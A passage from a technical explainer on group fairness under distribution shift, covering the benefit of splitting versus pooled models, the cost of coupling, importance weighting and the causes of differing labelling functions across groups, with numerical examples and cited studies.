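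Under squared loss, Lemma 2 gives a cost of a quarter of the average squared difference between the labelling functions, which is Theorem 1's upper bound. For the same average difference, a few large differences therefore produce a higher cost than many small ones. If the labelling functions differ by 0.3 for everyone, the cost is 0.0225. If they differ by 0.6 for half the people and agree for the rest, the squared-loss cost doubles to 0.045, while the labelling disagreement stays at 0.3 and the absolute-loss cost at 0.15.

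If no feature value occurs in both groups, a group-blind model can do as well as separate models for each group, however much the labelling functions differ, because each person's features reveal their group.

Multi-group learning, a related branch of research, makes group membership a function of the features. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) defines groups this way and compares one predictor's loss on each group with that of the best rule for that group. The groups can share members, but everyone with the same features belongs to the same groups, so each x has a single probability of a positive label. A predictor based on these probabilities is optimal for every group at once, and the conflict that Wang and colleagues study does not arise.

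Most real groups lie somewhere between full overlap and none. In the low/high population, moving more of group 0 to low and more of group 1 to high reduces the overlap while the labelling disagreement stays at 0.3:

| Share of group 0 at low and of group 1 at high | Total variation distance | Cost, absolute loss | Cost, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.0144 |
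| 95% | 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.0043 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the total variation distance between the groups' covariate distributions is 0.6, the increase in squared loss from using a group-blind model is still 64% of its maximum. The distributions can therefore differ substantially without reducing this increase much.

### How average loss hides a small group's loss

The benefit of splitting does not depend on group sizes, because it looks at the worst-off group. Developers more often look at average loss over the whole population. Wang and colleagues call the reduction in that average the population benefit of splitting, and their Proposition 1 bounds it for absolute loss. If the smaller group is a share π of the population and D is the labelling disagreement over its features, then

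π · (D − E) ≤ population benefit ≤ π · D.

The term E comes from feature values where members of the smaller group outnumber those of the larger one. At these values, the model that minimises average loss follows the smaller group's labelling function, so the smaller group loses no accuracy there.

When group 1 is 10% of the low/high population, it is outnumbered at both low and high, so E is zero and both bounds equal 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The model with the lowest average absolute loss uses group 0's labelling function for everyone. Its predictions are exactly right for group 0 and 0.3 too low for every member of group 1. If group 1 were 1% of the population, the average loss would fall to 0.003, although the predictions for its members would still be 0.3 too low.

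The best model for the worst-off group gives each group a loss of 0.06. The other model has a lower average loss, 0.03, but group 1's loss under it is five times as high as under the first model. A developer who compares the two models by average loss would therefore choose the one that is worse for group 1.

### When only the probabilities are wrong

These errors may not change decisions. In the low/high example, both groups' chances are below 0.5 at low and above 0.5 at high. If the developer gives a "yes" whenever the predicted chance is above 0.5, everyone at high gets one and no one at low does, whether the developer uses the pooled model or split models, and whatever the size of group 1.

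A pooled prediction lies between the two groups' labelling functions, so for any threshold, if both functions are on the same side, the prediction is too. The difference between the functions then matters only when the probability itself is used, such as when telling a patient their risk. If the functions are on opposite sides of the threshold, making the same decision for both groups is wrong for one of them.

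Other thresholds do cause problems in the example. With a threshold of 0.3, people at low in group 1 should get a "yes" because their chance is 0.4, but the pooled model gives them a "no". With a threshold of 0.8, people at high should get a "yes" only if they are in group 1. When the groups are equally large, the pooled prediction for people at high is 0.84, so they all get a "yes", even those in group 0, whose chance is 0.6. When group 1 is 10% of the population, the prediction falls to 0.69, and the model gives a "no" to the 80% of group 1 who have a 0.9 chance.

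When the labelling functions stay on the same side of one half, each group's records can still help the developer find the best decisions for the other. Cai and Wei prove that the value of the other population's records depends on how far its probabilities are from one half. At low, for instance, 90% of group 0 have negative labels, compared with 60% of group 1. Group 0's records therefore show more clearly than group 1's own that a negative label is more likely there.

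Wang and colleagues also define the benefit of splitting for decisions, using the larger of a group's false positive and false negative rates as its loss. In the extreme case of their example, the groups have identical feature distributions, but one has positive labels exactly where the other has negative ones. Split models then make no mistakes, while the best group-blind model has a loss of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

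### What the impossibility result shows

If the labelling functions differ at feature values that occur in both groups, every group-blind model has a positive excess loss in at least one group, and the worst-off group's excess is at least ε_split. Neither more data nor a richer group-blind model can reduce this minimum, because it is calculated over every function of the features and assumes the distributions are known. Restricted model types and small samples create further problems, and splitting by group can make predictions worse when there are few records.

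The result does not say that both groups must lose. A model that uses y_0 for everyone is perfect for group 0 and leaves the whole cost to group 1. In proving Theorem 1, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on this trade-off: if group 0's excess squared loss is at most a small number e, then group 1's is at least

(E_1|Δ| − √(1 + χ²(P_1, P_0)) · √e)².

In the low/high example with group 1 at 10% of the population, the pooled model's excess for group 0 is about 0.0018. By the formula, any group-blind model with an excess that low for group 0 must have an excess of at least 0.050 for group 1. The pooled model's actual excess for group 1 is 0.052, close to this minimum.

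Wang and colleagues' summary of Theorem 1 is too strong when the labelling functions differ only slightly. They say that no classifier can perform well on both groups if covariate shift fails and the groups have similar feature distributions. But if the labelling functions differ by 0.02 everywhere, using a group-blind model adds at most 0.0001 to the squared loss, which would matter in few applications. A developer therefore needs to know how large the difference is, and where it occurs, before concluding that a group-blind model is unsuitable.

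The loss of accuracy also depends on which features are recorded. Adding a feature changes both labelling functions, and if that feature accounts for the difference between the groups, the loss disappears even though the model still doesn't use group membership.

### Comparison with the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

The 2010 theorems by Ben-David and colleagues concern a different obstacle. Their learner has labelled examples from the source domain but only unlabelled ones from the target domain. They prove that covariate shift does not guarantee success even when combined with either of two further assumptions:

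- A single rule in the model class has low error in both domains.
- The feature distributions are close, as measured by events that the model class can distinguish.

The proof for close feature distributions again uses the alternating points on a line. Covariate shift holds whether the target points are all labelled 0 or all labelled 1, and the learner gets the same data in both cases. Whatever rule it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

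Labels from the target domain would show how to label the in-between points. If those points were labelled 1, an unrestricted model could label each set of points correctly, and the benefit of splitting would be zero. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the developer already knows both labelling functions, but no single function can match both. Covariate shift removes that difficulty, but the theorems of Ben-David and colleagues hold even under covariate shift.

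Their work does apply to demographic groups when a developer has outcomes for only one group. In another pair of examples, the source covers a line from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target covers only 0.9 to 1. The model must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for the whole target. Reweighting the source examples to match the target's features makes it predict 1. This lowers the target error from 100% to zero if covariate shift holds, but raises it from zero to 100% if the target's labels are all 0. The developer cannot tell from the available data which case applies.

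Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible feature values grows. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled and come from the target. More data can therefore help with this problem, though a great deal may be needed, but no amount of data reduces the benefit of splitting.

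The effect of overlap between the groups' features also depends on whether the developer has labels from both groups. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a standard upper bound on the target error of a model trained only on source data. The bound is the sum of the lowest error achievable on the target, twice the labelling disagreement, twice the total variation distance between the feature distributions, and a term for limited data. A greater distance weakens this guarantee because the source examples are less informative about the target. But when the developer has labels from both groups, a greater distance makes a group-blind model's task easier, because fewer people share features with members of the other group.

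## Simple models and small samples

The calculations so far of the benefit of splitting allow a model to be any function of the features and assume that the developer knows the distributions. In practice, a developer chooses a type of model, such as logistic regression, and trains it on a limited number of records. Because the type of model is restricted, two groups can need different models even if they have the same labelling function. Small samples can also make a shared model the better choice for groups whose labelling functions differ.

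### Two straight lines for one curve

Suppose both groups share the labelling function y(x) = x²/4. Group 0's members are spread evenly over feature values from 0 to 1, and group 1's over values from 1 to 2, so covariate shift holds exactly. The developer, who does not know the curve's shape, fits straight lines by least squares to plenty of data. The table gives each line's average squared distance from the labelling function.

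| Line fitted to | Equation | Squared error, group 0 | Squared error, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.25x − 0.04 | 0.00035 | 0.084 |
| Group 1 | 0.75x − 0.54 | 0.084 | 0.00035 |
| Both, groups of equal size | 0.50x − 0.17 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Both, group 1 is 10% of the data | 0.40x − 0.11 | 0.0024 | 0.018 |

When the groups are the same size, the pooled line has 16 times the squared error of the separate lines. This is because the squared error of the best line on this curve grows with the fourth power of the width it covers, and the pooled line covers twice the width. When group 1 supplies a tenth of the data, the pooled line's squared error on that group is about 50 times that of the group's own line.

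Each group's own line is its best-in-class classifier, the model of the chosen type with the lowest loss on that group. Classifier disagreement is the average absolute difference between the two groups' best-in-class classifiers over one group's features. Here the lines differ by 0.5(x − 1), so the classifier disagreement is 0.25 over either group, while the labelling disagreement is zero. If the developer adds x² as a feature, both groups' best models become x²/4, and the pooled model has no error.

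The disagreement arises because the comparison also applies each line to the other group's features, where it was never fitted. At x = 0, for example, group 1's line predicts an impossible probability of −0.54. On its own group's features, each line is typically within 0.02 of the curve.

Write h_0* and h_1* for the best-in-class classifiers. By the triangle inequality,

|classifier disagreement − labelling disagreement| ≤ E_s|h_0* − y_0| + E_s|h_1* − y_1|.

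All four quantities are averages over the same group's features. Classifier disagreement therefore reliably measures how far the groups depart from covariate shift only if the model type fits both groups well and each classifier stays close to its own group's labelling function at the other group's feature values.

Groups with overlapping features can show the same effect. If 80% of group 0 lies between 0 and 1 and 20% between 1 and 2, with the shares reversed for group 1, the best lines have slopes of 0.45 and 0.55. The classifier disagreement is then 0.05.

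The measure can also miss a real difference between the two labelling functions, because the best yes/no decisions are the same wherever both functions are above one half or both are below it.

### Splitting with a restricted model type

Wang and colleagues adapt the benefit of splitting to a chosen model class by requiring the group-blind model and the split models to come from the same class. For absolute loss, their Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on the benefit,

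min_s E_s|h_1* − h_0*|,

and a lower bound,

½ · max_s E_s|h_1* − h_0*| − d_TV(P_0, P_1) − (3/2) · (L_0(h_0*) + L_1(h_1*)).

The upper bound comes from using h_0* for everyone. Group 0's loss stays the same, and group 1's loss rises by at most the disagreement between h_0* and h_1* on group 1's features. Using h_1* for everyone gives the same result with the groups swapped, and the developer can choose the better option.

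For the lower bound, suppose some group-blind model h is accurate for both groups. If the best-in-class classifiers are accurate too, h must be close to h_0* on group 0's features and close to h_1* on group 1's. When the groups have similar features, h is also close to h_1* on group 0's features, so h_0* and h_1* must be close there. If h_0* and h_1* disagree a lot, no such h exists. The subtracted terms account for dissimilar features and inaccurate best-in-class classifiers.

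For the straight lines above, the upper bound is 0.25 and the true benefit is 0.047. The lower bound is negative because the groups share no feature values, which makes the total variation distance 1. The upper bound does not shrink as the groups' features move apart, unlike the one for unrestricted models, so the theorem allows a wide range of benefits when the groups are dissimilar.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much the model class matters within that range. Group 0's feature follows a bell curve centred on −μ, and its members have label 1 when x > −μ. Group 1's is centred on μ, and its members have label 1 when x < μ. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Now compare two model classes:

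- Threshold rules answer "yes" on one side of a cut-off. Each group's own rule is perfect, but any shared threshold is wrong for at least half of one group. The benefit of splitting is 1/2.
- Interval rules answer "yes" between two cut-offs. A shared rule that answers "yes" between −μ and μ is wrong only for members of group 0 above μ and members of group 1 below −μ. With μ = 1 that is 2.3% of each group, and the share falls towards zero as μ grows.

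The threshold rules in this example would fail even if the groups had the same labelling function. Suppose everyone between −μ and μ has label 1 and everyone else has label 0, whatever their group. Covariate shift then holds exactly, and for large μ the benefit of splitting under threshold rules is still close to 1/2.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that when the groups differ in both features and labelling functions, a richer model class leaves less to gain from splitting. They prove a version of this for neural networks with one hidden layer of k units. The benefit is at most

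min_s √(E_s[(y_1 − y_0)²]) · √(1 − d_TV(P_0, P_1)) + 2 · diam(X) · C / √k.

The term on the left comes from the bound for unrestricted models and is zero under covariate shift. The other term arises because the network is finite. In it, diam(X) is the largest distance between two feature values, and C is larger when the equally weighted pooled prediction varies more sharply. Halving this term takes four times as many units.

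### When even a group-aware model is too simple

Giving a model access to group membership does not always resolve the conflict. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes two groups whose labels depend on one feature, x₁, in opposite ways. People with positive x₁ have the positive label in the majority group and the negative label in the minority group. The most accurate group-blind linear classifier is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority.

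Even with group membership x₂ as an input, the linear rule cannot exceed 50% accuracy on both groups at once, because it compares w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b with zero and w₁ has the same sign for everyone. To do better, the rule would also need the product x₁x₂ as an input.

Dwork and colleagues measure this limitation by the cost of coupling. For a model class C and a loss function, it is

max over populations of [lowest loss of one model from C − lowest loss of one model from C per group].

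Dwork and colleagues prove that the loss of the best single model can exceed the loss from using the best separate model for each group by at least 1/4. This holds for linear regression with squared loss, linear yes/no classifiers, and decision trees with a bounded number of leaves. Both losses are averages over the whole population, and the single model may use group membership.

In a small example, the cost of coupling is 1/4 for both linear regression and linear classification. Let x₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability in two equally large groups, and let the label equal x₁ in one group and 1 − x₁ in the other. Separate models make no errors. Given both x₁ and the group as inputs, the best single linear regression predicts 0.5 for everyone, with a squared loss of 0.25. The best single linear classifier gets three of the four combinations of x₁ and group right, so its error rate is 25%. A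 single decision tree could branch on the group and then on x₁, but a tree of limited size may not have room for two different full-sized trees. Trees of unlimited size have no cost of coupling.

The added loss also implies a conflict between groups. If it equals φ, there is a population where any single model the developer picks gives some group a loss at least φ higher than it would have under another model from the same class.

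The cost of coupling compares split models with a group-aware model, while the benefit of splitting compares them with a group-blind one. The benefit of splitting is also measured for the worst-off group rather than averaged over the population. In the four-combination example, a group-blind classifier leaves at least one group with an error rate of 50%. Wang and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers and decision trees, some populations have a benefit of splitting of at least 1/2.

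For a developer, the most important difference is that the cost of coupling is a maximum over all possible populations, while the benefit of splitting is calculated for one population at a time. The cost of coupling therefore describes a model type, and a value of 1/4 for linear models does not mean that a particular hospital's patients would gain anything from separate models.

### Splitting a limited number of records

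Training a separate model for each group can reduce accuracy when data is limited, because each model learns only from its own group's records and may fit random noise if there are few of them. If the distributions were known, splitting could not reduce accuracy, because each group could always keep the shared model.

The following approximation shows the size of the problem. When a linear model has p weights and trains on n records, the errors in its estimated weights add roughly σ²p/n to its squared loss, where σ² is the noise. Take p = 20 and σ² = 0.2, and suppose that group 0 is so large that the pooled model reproduces its labelling function almost exactly. If the labelling functions differ by 0.1 everywhere, the pooled model adds 0.1² = 0.01 to group 1's squared loss. A separate model for group 1 adds about 4/n:

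| Records from group 1 | Added loss, pooled model | Added loss, separate model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With 100 records, splitting makes group 1 worse off, even though the covariate shift assumption does not hold and the pooled model is wrong about every member of the group. If the labelling functions differed by 0.2, splitting would help once there were about 100 records.

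Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers this situation for yes/no classifiers. They define the sample-limited benefit of splitting by training the group-blind and split models on the available records and comparing the worst-off group's loss on new cases. It can be negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

(smaller classifier disagreement) + Ω

and at least

½ · (larger classifier disagreement) − d_TV − 3λ − Ω.

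The bounds depend on four factors:

- the disagreement between the two trained split models, averaged over each group's records
- the total variation distance between the two samples' feature distributions
- the average training error of the split models, λ
- a term for sample size and model complexity, Ω.

The last factor is new compared with Theorem 3. It is

Ω = 4 · max_s √((2D · log(6n_s) + 2 · log(8/δ)) / n_s),

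where n_s is the number of records from group s and D is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model class can label in every possible way. The smaller group determines Ω, and a more complex model class raises it. A richer class can therefore remove the conflict between groups in principle while making it harder to learn either group's model from the records at hand.

Theorem 4 is more useful for identifying the factors than for making the decision. For linear classifiers with ten features, D is 11. If the smaller group has 1,000 records and δ is 0.05, Ω is about 1.8, although two error rates cannot differ by more than 1. With 100,000 records, Ω is still about 0.22. The lower bound is also weak when features are continuous, because two samples then rarely contain exactly the same value. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1 and the bound is negative, however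 similar the populations are.

Developers can also compromise between splitting and pooling. Dwork and colleagues train a model for each group on that group's records at full weight and everyone else's at a lower weight θ, between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 gives split models, and setting it to 1 gives a pooled model. The best θ depends on Δ, a bound on how much the loss difference between any two models can vary from group to group. If Δ is small, a model that beats another in one group does so by a similar margin in the others, so the other groups' records are useful for choosing that group's model.

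In the bound that Dwork and colleagues derive, the best θ is exactly zero once the group has at least

(2/Δ²) · log(2|C|/δ)

records, where |C| is the number of models in the class. With a million models and δ = 0.05, a group needs about 3,500 records if Δ is 0.1, and 87,500 if Δ is 0.02. Below that number, other groups' records reduce the bound. In their own experiments, Dwork and colleagues choose θ by testing candidate values on held-out data instead.

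Δ can be large even under covariate shift. In the quadratic example, the two groups share a labelling function, but each group's line fits that group far better than the other group's line does.

### Importance weighting

If the groups share a labelling function, a developer can borrow records more selectively, by giving the most weight to people whose feature values are common in the group that the model is for. This is importance weighting, the method that Shimodaira analysed for sample surveys. To estimate group 1's loss from group 0's records, each record gets the weight

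w(x) = P_1(x) / P_0(x).

The weights correct only the feature distribution. Under covariate shift, that is enough to make the weighted average loss over group 0 equal the ordinary average loss over group 1.

Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* that weighting matters when the model class is restricted or data are limited, because the fitted model then depends partly on the population it was trained on. Weights are unnecessary with unlimited data and an unrestricted model class, since ordinary training finds the shared labelling function wherever there are records. In one of their applications, they train models of healthcare spending on survey respondents earning less than $21,000 a year and apply them to everyone else.

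Weighting helps a simple model by changing where it makes its errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018) point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere. Weighting some errors more than others therefore usually changes the line. In the overlapping version of the quadratic example, 80% of group 0 lies between 0 and 1 and 80% of group 1 lies between 1 and 2. If only group 0 has labels, its records below 1 get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and those above 1 get a weight of 4. The unweighted line has a squared error of 0.0084 on group 1, while the weighted line has an error of 0.0049, the lowest any line can achieve for that group.

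Weighting makes the fit noisier, because most of the weight falls on a fifth of the records. With these weights, an average estimated from 1,000 records is about as precise as one estimated from 308 equally weighted records. If the model includes a squared term, the weighted and unweighted fits both converge on x²/4, so weighting adds noise without improving accuracy.

In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) study linear regression with each importance weight raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the ordinary fit, and a power of 1 gives full importance weighting. If the linear model is correct, every power leads to the same coefficients in the limit, and the ordinary fit has the lowest expected error in finite samples. If the model is wrong, only full weighting is certain to converge on the best coefficients for the target population,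 but large weights increase the variance.

To see which effect was larger on real data, Zhang and colleagues predicted the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 from 50 to 200 records of births in 2016. Full weighting had a higher average error than no weighting at every sample size. A weighted combination of fits, each with the weights raised to a different power, did best.

The variance can become extreme when there are many features. In *TILT*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) trained a deliberately small neural network on 1,024 records with 4,096 features, moving the source population's average increasingly far from the target's. They used exact weights rather than estimates, but the weighted network's accuracy still deteriorated rapidly. At their largest shift, the average squared weight is e⁹, or about 8,100, so by the calculation used above, all 1,024 records are worth less than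 one. Their alternative adds an auxiliary function to the model during training, penalises it on target features and discards it afterwards. This works like weighting with bounded weights, and it remained the most stable method in the test.

Part of that variance is avoidable if many features are unrelated to the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, note that a shift in an irrelevant feature still changes the weights, which raises the variance without improving the fit, while ignoring a shift in a relevant feature causes bias. They therefore learn a smaller set of features that retains the information about the label, and compute the weights from those. When the weights are unbounded, Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, cap the largest ones and prove that a family of flexible regression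 methods can still learn at a near-optimal rate. Their results also cover true functions outside the model class, provided the methods can approach them with more data, which a straight line cannot do for a curve.

Weighting cannot make up for feature values that never occur in the source. In the original quadratic example, group 0 has no records above 1 to weight. Weighting also does not correct a difference in labelling functions, because the weighted model still estimates y_0, not y_1.

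### Why weights lose their effect in flexible models

When data are plentiful, reweighting the training examples should not change a model flexible enough to represent the shared labelling function, because that function is best under any weighting. Reweighting can also have no effect on a large neural network that fits every training label, because there are no training errors for the weights to trade off.

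If a line separates the two labels perfectly, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss can always reduce its loss further by scaling up its parameters. The parameters therefore grow without limit, while their direction converges to that of the separating line with the widest margin, the largest distance to the nearest training points. This line depends only on where the points are, so giving some points more weight does not change it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends the theory to deep models.

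Byrd and Lipton tested the idea by training networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. When predictions for each weighting were decided by majority vote over nine random starts, networks with different weights agreed on an average of 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights and different random starts. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern in networks, but weights still corrected imbalance in traditional models.

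Weights can still change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at about step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified model of this effect, training ends at the same solution with or without weights, so the advantage lasts only if the developer stops early.

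Developers also apply weighting to smaller models. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) considers retraining only a network's last layer, in the case where that layer has too few parameters to fit every example. It must then make errors somewhere, as a straight line does when fitted to a curve.

These experiments weight examples by label rather than by features or group, but the argument about margins applies to any fixed positive weights. Under covariate shift, it may do little harm if the weights lose their effect, because a flexible model can fit both groups without them. The loss matters more when the groups' labelling functions differ at shared feature values, because the weights should then determine how the model divides its error between the groups. If a developer counts each record from a small group nine times, a network trained until it fits every label may behave as if each record had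 counted once.

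## Why groups come to have different labelling functions

Whether covariate shift holds across groups depends on the chosen features and label, so it can hold in one data set and fail in another that describes the same people. For example, men and women with the same income may repay loans at different rates because one group tends to have more savings, but men and women with the same income and savings may repay at the same rate. The choice of label also matters because two groups can be equally likely to commit another offence but not equally likely to be arrested for it.

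### Six causal graphs

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs to represent the ways groups can differ. An arrow from X (the features) to Y (the label) means that the features influence the label. A double-headed arrow between S (group membership) and X means that an unobserved factor influences the features and is more common in one group than in the other. None of the graphs shows group membership as a direct cause of the features or the label.

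| Difference between groups | Causal graph | Equal labelling functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | S ↔ X → Y | Yes |
| Outcome shift | X → Y ↔ S | No |
| Complex shift, features cause label | S ↔ X → Y ↔ S | No |
| Label shift | S ↔ Y → X | No |
| Presentation shift | Y → X ↔ S | No |
| Complex shift, label causes features | S ↔ Y → X ↔ S | No |

Under covariate shift, group and label are related only through the features, so they are unrelated among people with the same features. Under outcome shift, they are related in some other way too, so a difference between groups can remain even among people with the same features.

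The six graphs assume that the features and labels are accurate and that the sample represents the population. Measurement errors and selection can make labelling functions differ in the data even when they are equal in the population.

### A cause that nobody measured

Suppose that the label depends on X and on an unmeasured factor U, which varies between the groups: X → Y ← U ↔ S. Suppose also that people with the same X and U have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. The labelling function is then an average over U:

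y_s(x) = Σ_u P(Y = 1 | X = x, U = u) · P(U = u | X = x, S = s)

Take borrowers with a certain income. Those with savings have a 0.9 chance of repaying and those without have a 0.5 chance, in both groups. At this income, 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have savings, so

y_0(x) = 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.80
y_1(x) = 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.60.

The difference of 0.20 is the effect of savings on repayment (0.4) multiplied by the difference between the groups in the share of people with savings (0.5). If either factor is zero, the labelling functions are equal at this income. The shares are compared among people with the same x, so if group 0 has more savings only because it has higher incomes, covariate shift still holds when savings are left out.

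Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, constructed a case of this kind using two American states. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who was employed, leaving out education. It classified 70% of people correctly in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When they trained a new model on West Virginia data with education included, it classified 70% of people in Maryland correctly.

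In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect when predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. A model trained in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding the ability to speak English as a feature raised these accuracies to 81.8% and 79.7%. Because the model was trained only on Californians, the new feature cannot have helped merely by identifying who was Puerto Rican.

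### Labels that cause the features

If a disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both, the graph is S ↔ Y → X, which is label shift. Covariate shift then does not hold, because the same symptoms imply different chances of disease in the two groups, just as flu symptoms are more likely to mean flu in winter than in summer. Observing the symptoms multiplies each group's odds of disease by the same likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the symptoms are among people with the disease as among people without it, so the odds remain higher in the group where the disease is more common.

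Suppose that the likelihood ratio is 4 and that 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have the disease. The odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9 in group 0, a probability of 31%, and from 3/7 to 12/7 in group 1, a probability of 63%. The size of the gap depends on how informative the symptoms are:

| Likelihood ratio of the symptoms | Chance of disease, group 0 | Chance of disease, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 4% |
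| 4 | 31% | 63% |
| 100 | 92% | 98% |

Prevalence matters most when the symptoms leave the diagnosis in doubt. But on the log-odds scale, the groups differ by about 1.35 in every row. A group-aware logistic regression can represent this constant difference exactly with a single coefficient for group membership.

Prevalence can also change over time. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* describes a hospital that trains a model on records from 2019 and still uses it in 2023, after environmental factors have made the disease more common in one group. If prevalence began at 10% in both groups and rose to 30% in one, covariate shift across groups would have held in 2019 but not in 2023, even though the disease still caused the same symptoms. The model would detect the same share of each group's sick people as before, but a positive result would mean a higher chance of disease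 in the group where prevalence rose.

Under presentation shift, the groups have the same prevalence but different likelihood ratios. If 30% of each group has the disease and a symptom has a likelihood ratio of 4 in one group and 2 in the other, the chance of disease given the symptom is 63% in the first group and 46% in the second.

### Errors in the features

Let Z be a person's true level of some trait, such as knowledge of a subject, and let X be a noisy measurement of it, such as an exam score. The label Y depends only on Z, and the groups S differ only in how Z is distributed. The causal graph is S ↔ Z → Y, with another arrow from Z to X. Even if the measurement is equally noisy for everyone, the distribution of true levels among people with the same score differs between groups.

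Suppose that Z follows a bell curve with variance 1 in each group, centred on 0 in group 0 and on 1 in group 1. The reading adds an independent error, also bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the true values and the errors vary equally, the best estimate of Z lies halfway between the reading and the group's mean:

- Group 0: E[Z | X = x] = x/2
- Group 1: E[Z | X = x] = x/2 + 0.5

The same reading therefore implies true values 0.5 apart in the two groups. For example, a reading of 1 suggests a true value of 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. High true values are rarer in group 0, so a high reading there is more often due to chance.

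To turn this into a labelling function, suppose that a person has the positive label if and only if their true value, Z, is above 1. This rule is the same for both groups, but among people with a reading of 1, the chance of a positive label is 24% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, analyse this effect in linear regression. They assume unlimited data, accurate labels and the same noise for everyone, and still find that a group-blind model treats the groups differently. In one of their examples, the feature's true values average 1 in one group and 4 in the other, and the outcome equals the true value. Adding noise with variance 1 to the feature reduces the slope of the fitted line from 1 to 8/11. Predictions are then too high on average for the group with the lower mean and too low for the other, and the two groups'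 average errors differ by about 0.8.

Giving the model group membership removes this difference in average errors, but it also makes the model treat people who differ only in group differently. In the earlier example, two people with a true value of 1 both have readings that average 1, but their group-aware estimates average 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Khani and Liang therefore distinguish between the model's average errors for each group and its treatment of two people who differ only in group.

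They also added noise to three real data sets. The noise widened the gap in losses between groups for secondary-school grades and for crime rates in American communities, where the groups' features had different distributions. It did not widen the gap for law students' grades, where the distributions were similar.

The noise may also differ between groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found that a reported family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease among White participants but not among Black participants, whose family histories were probably less reliable.

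### Labels recorded differently

A data set may contain a recorded label that differs from the true one. If the errors depend on group, the graph is X → Y → recorded label ← S. Let t_s be the chance that a true positive in group s has a positive recorded label, and f_s the chance that a true negative does. If these chances do not depend on the features, then

recorded y_s(x) = t_s · y_s(x) + f_s · (1 − y_s(x)).

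Suppose the true chance of a positive label at some x is 0.6 in both groups. Clerks record every label correctly in group 0 but record a third of the positives in group 1 as negatives. The recorded chances are then 0.6 and 0.4, so covariate shift holds for the true label but fails for the recorded one. Now suppose the true chances are 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, with the same recording errors. The recorded chances are both 0.4, so the real difference between the groups does not appear in the data.

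Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, derive this formula and call equality of the true labelling functions "We're All Equal". Their example is an invented data set of men and women with different degrees. The recorded chance of a positive label is 0 for men with a bachelor's degree, 3/4 for men with a master's and 1 for men with a doctorate. For women, the chances are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, each two thirds of the men's figure. This pattern could come from equal true labelling functions and a recorder who misses a third of women's positive labels, or from accurate records of a real difference. Favier and colleagues point out that many error rates can fit the same data, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

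Recording errors can also make a model less accurate. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, in which the researchers changed positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged racial group. Logistic regression's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was 0.67 with the original labels and 0.68 with a fifth of the group's positives changed. It fell to 0.58 with four fifths changed and 0.55 with all of them changed.

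Sometimes the recorded label is accurate but measures something other than the quantity of interest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted medical costs. It did not use race. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

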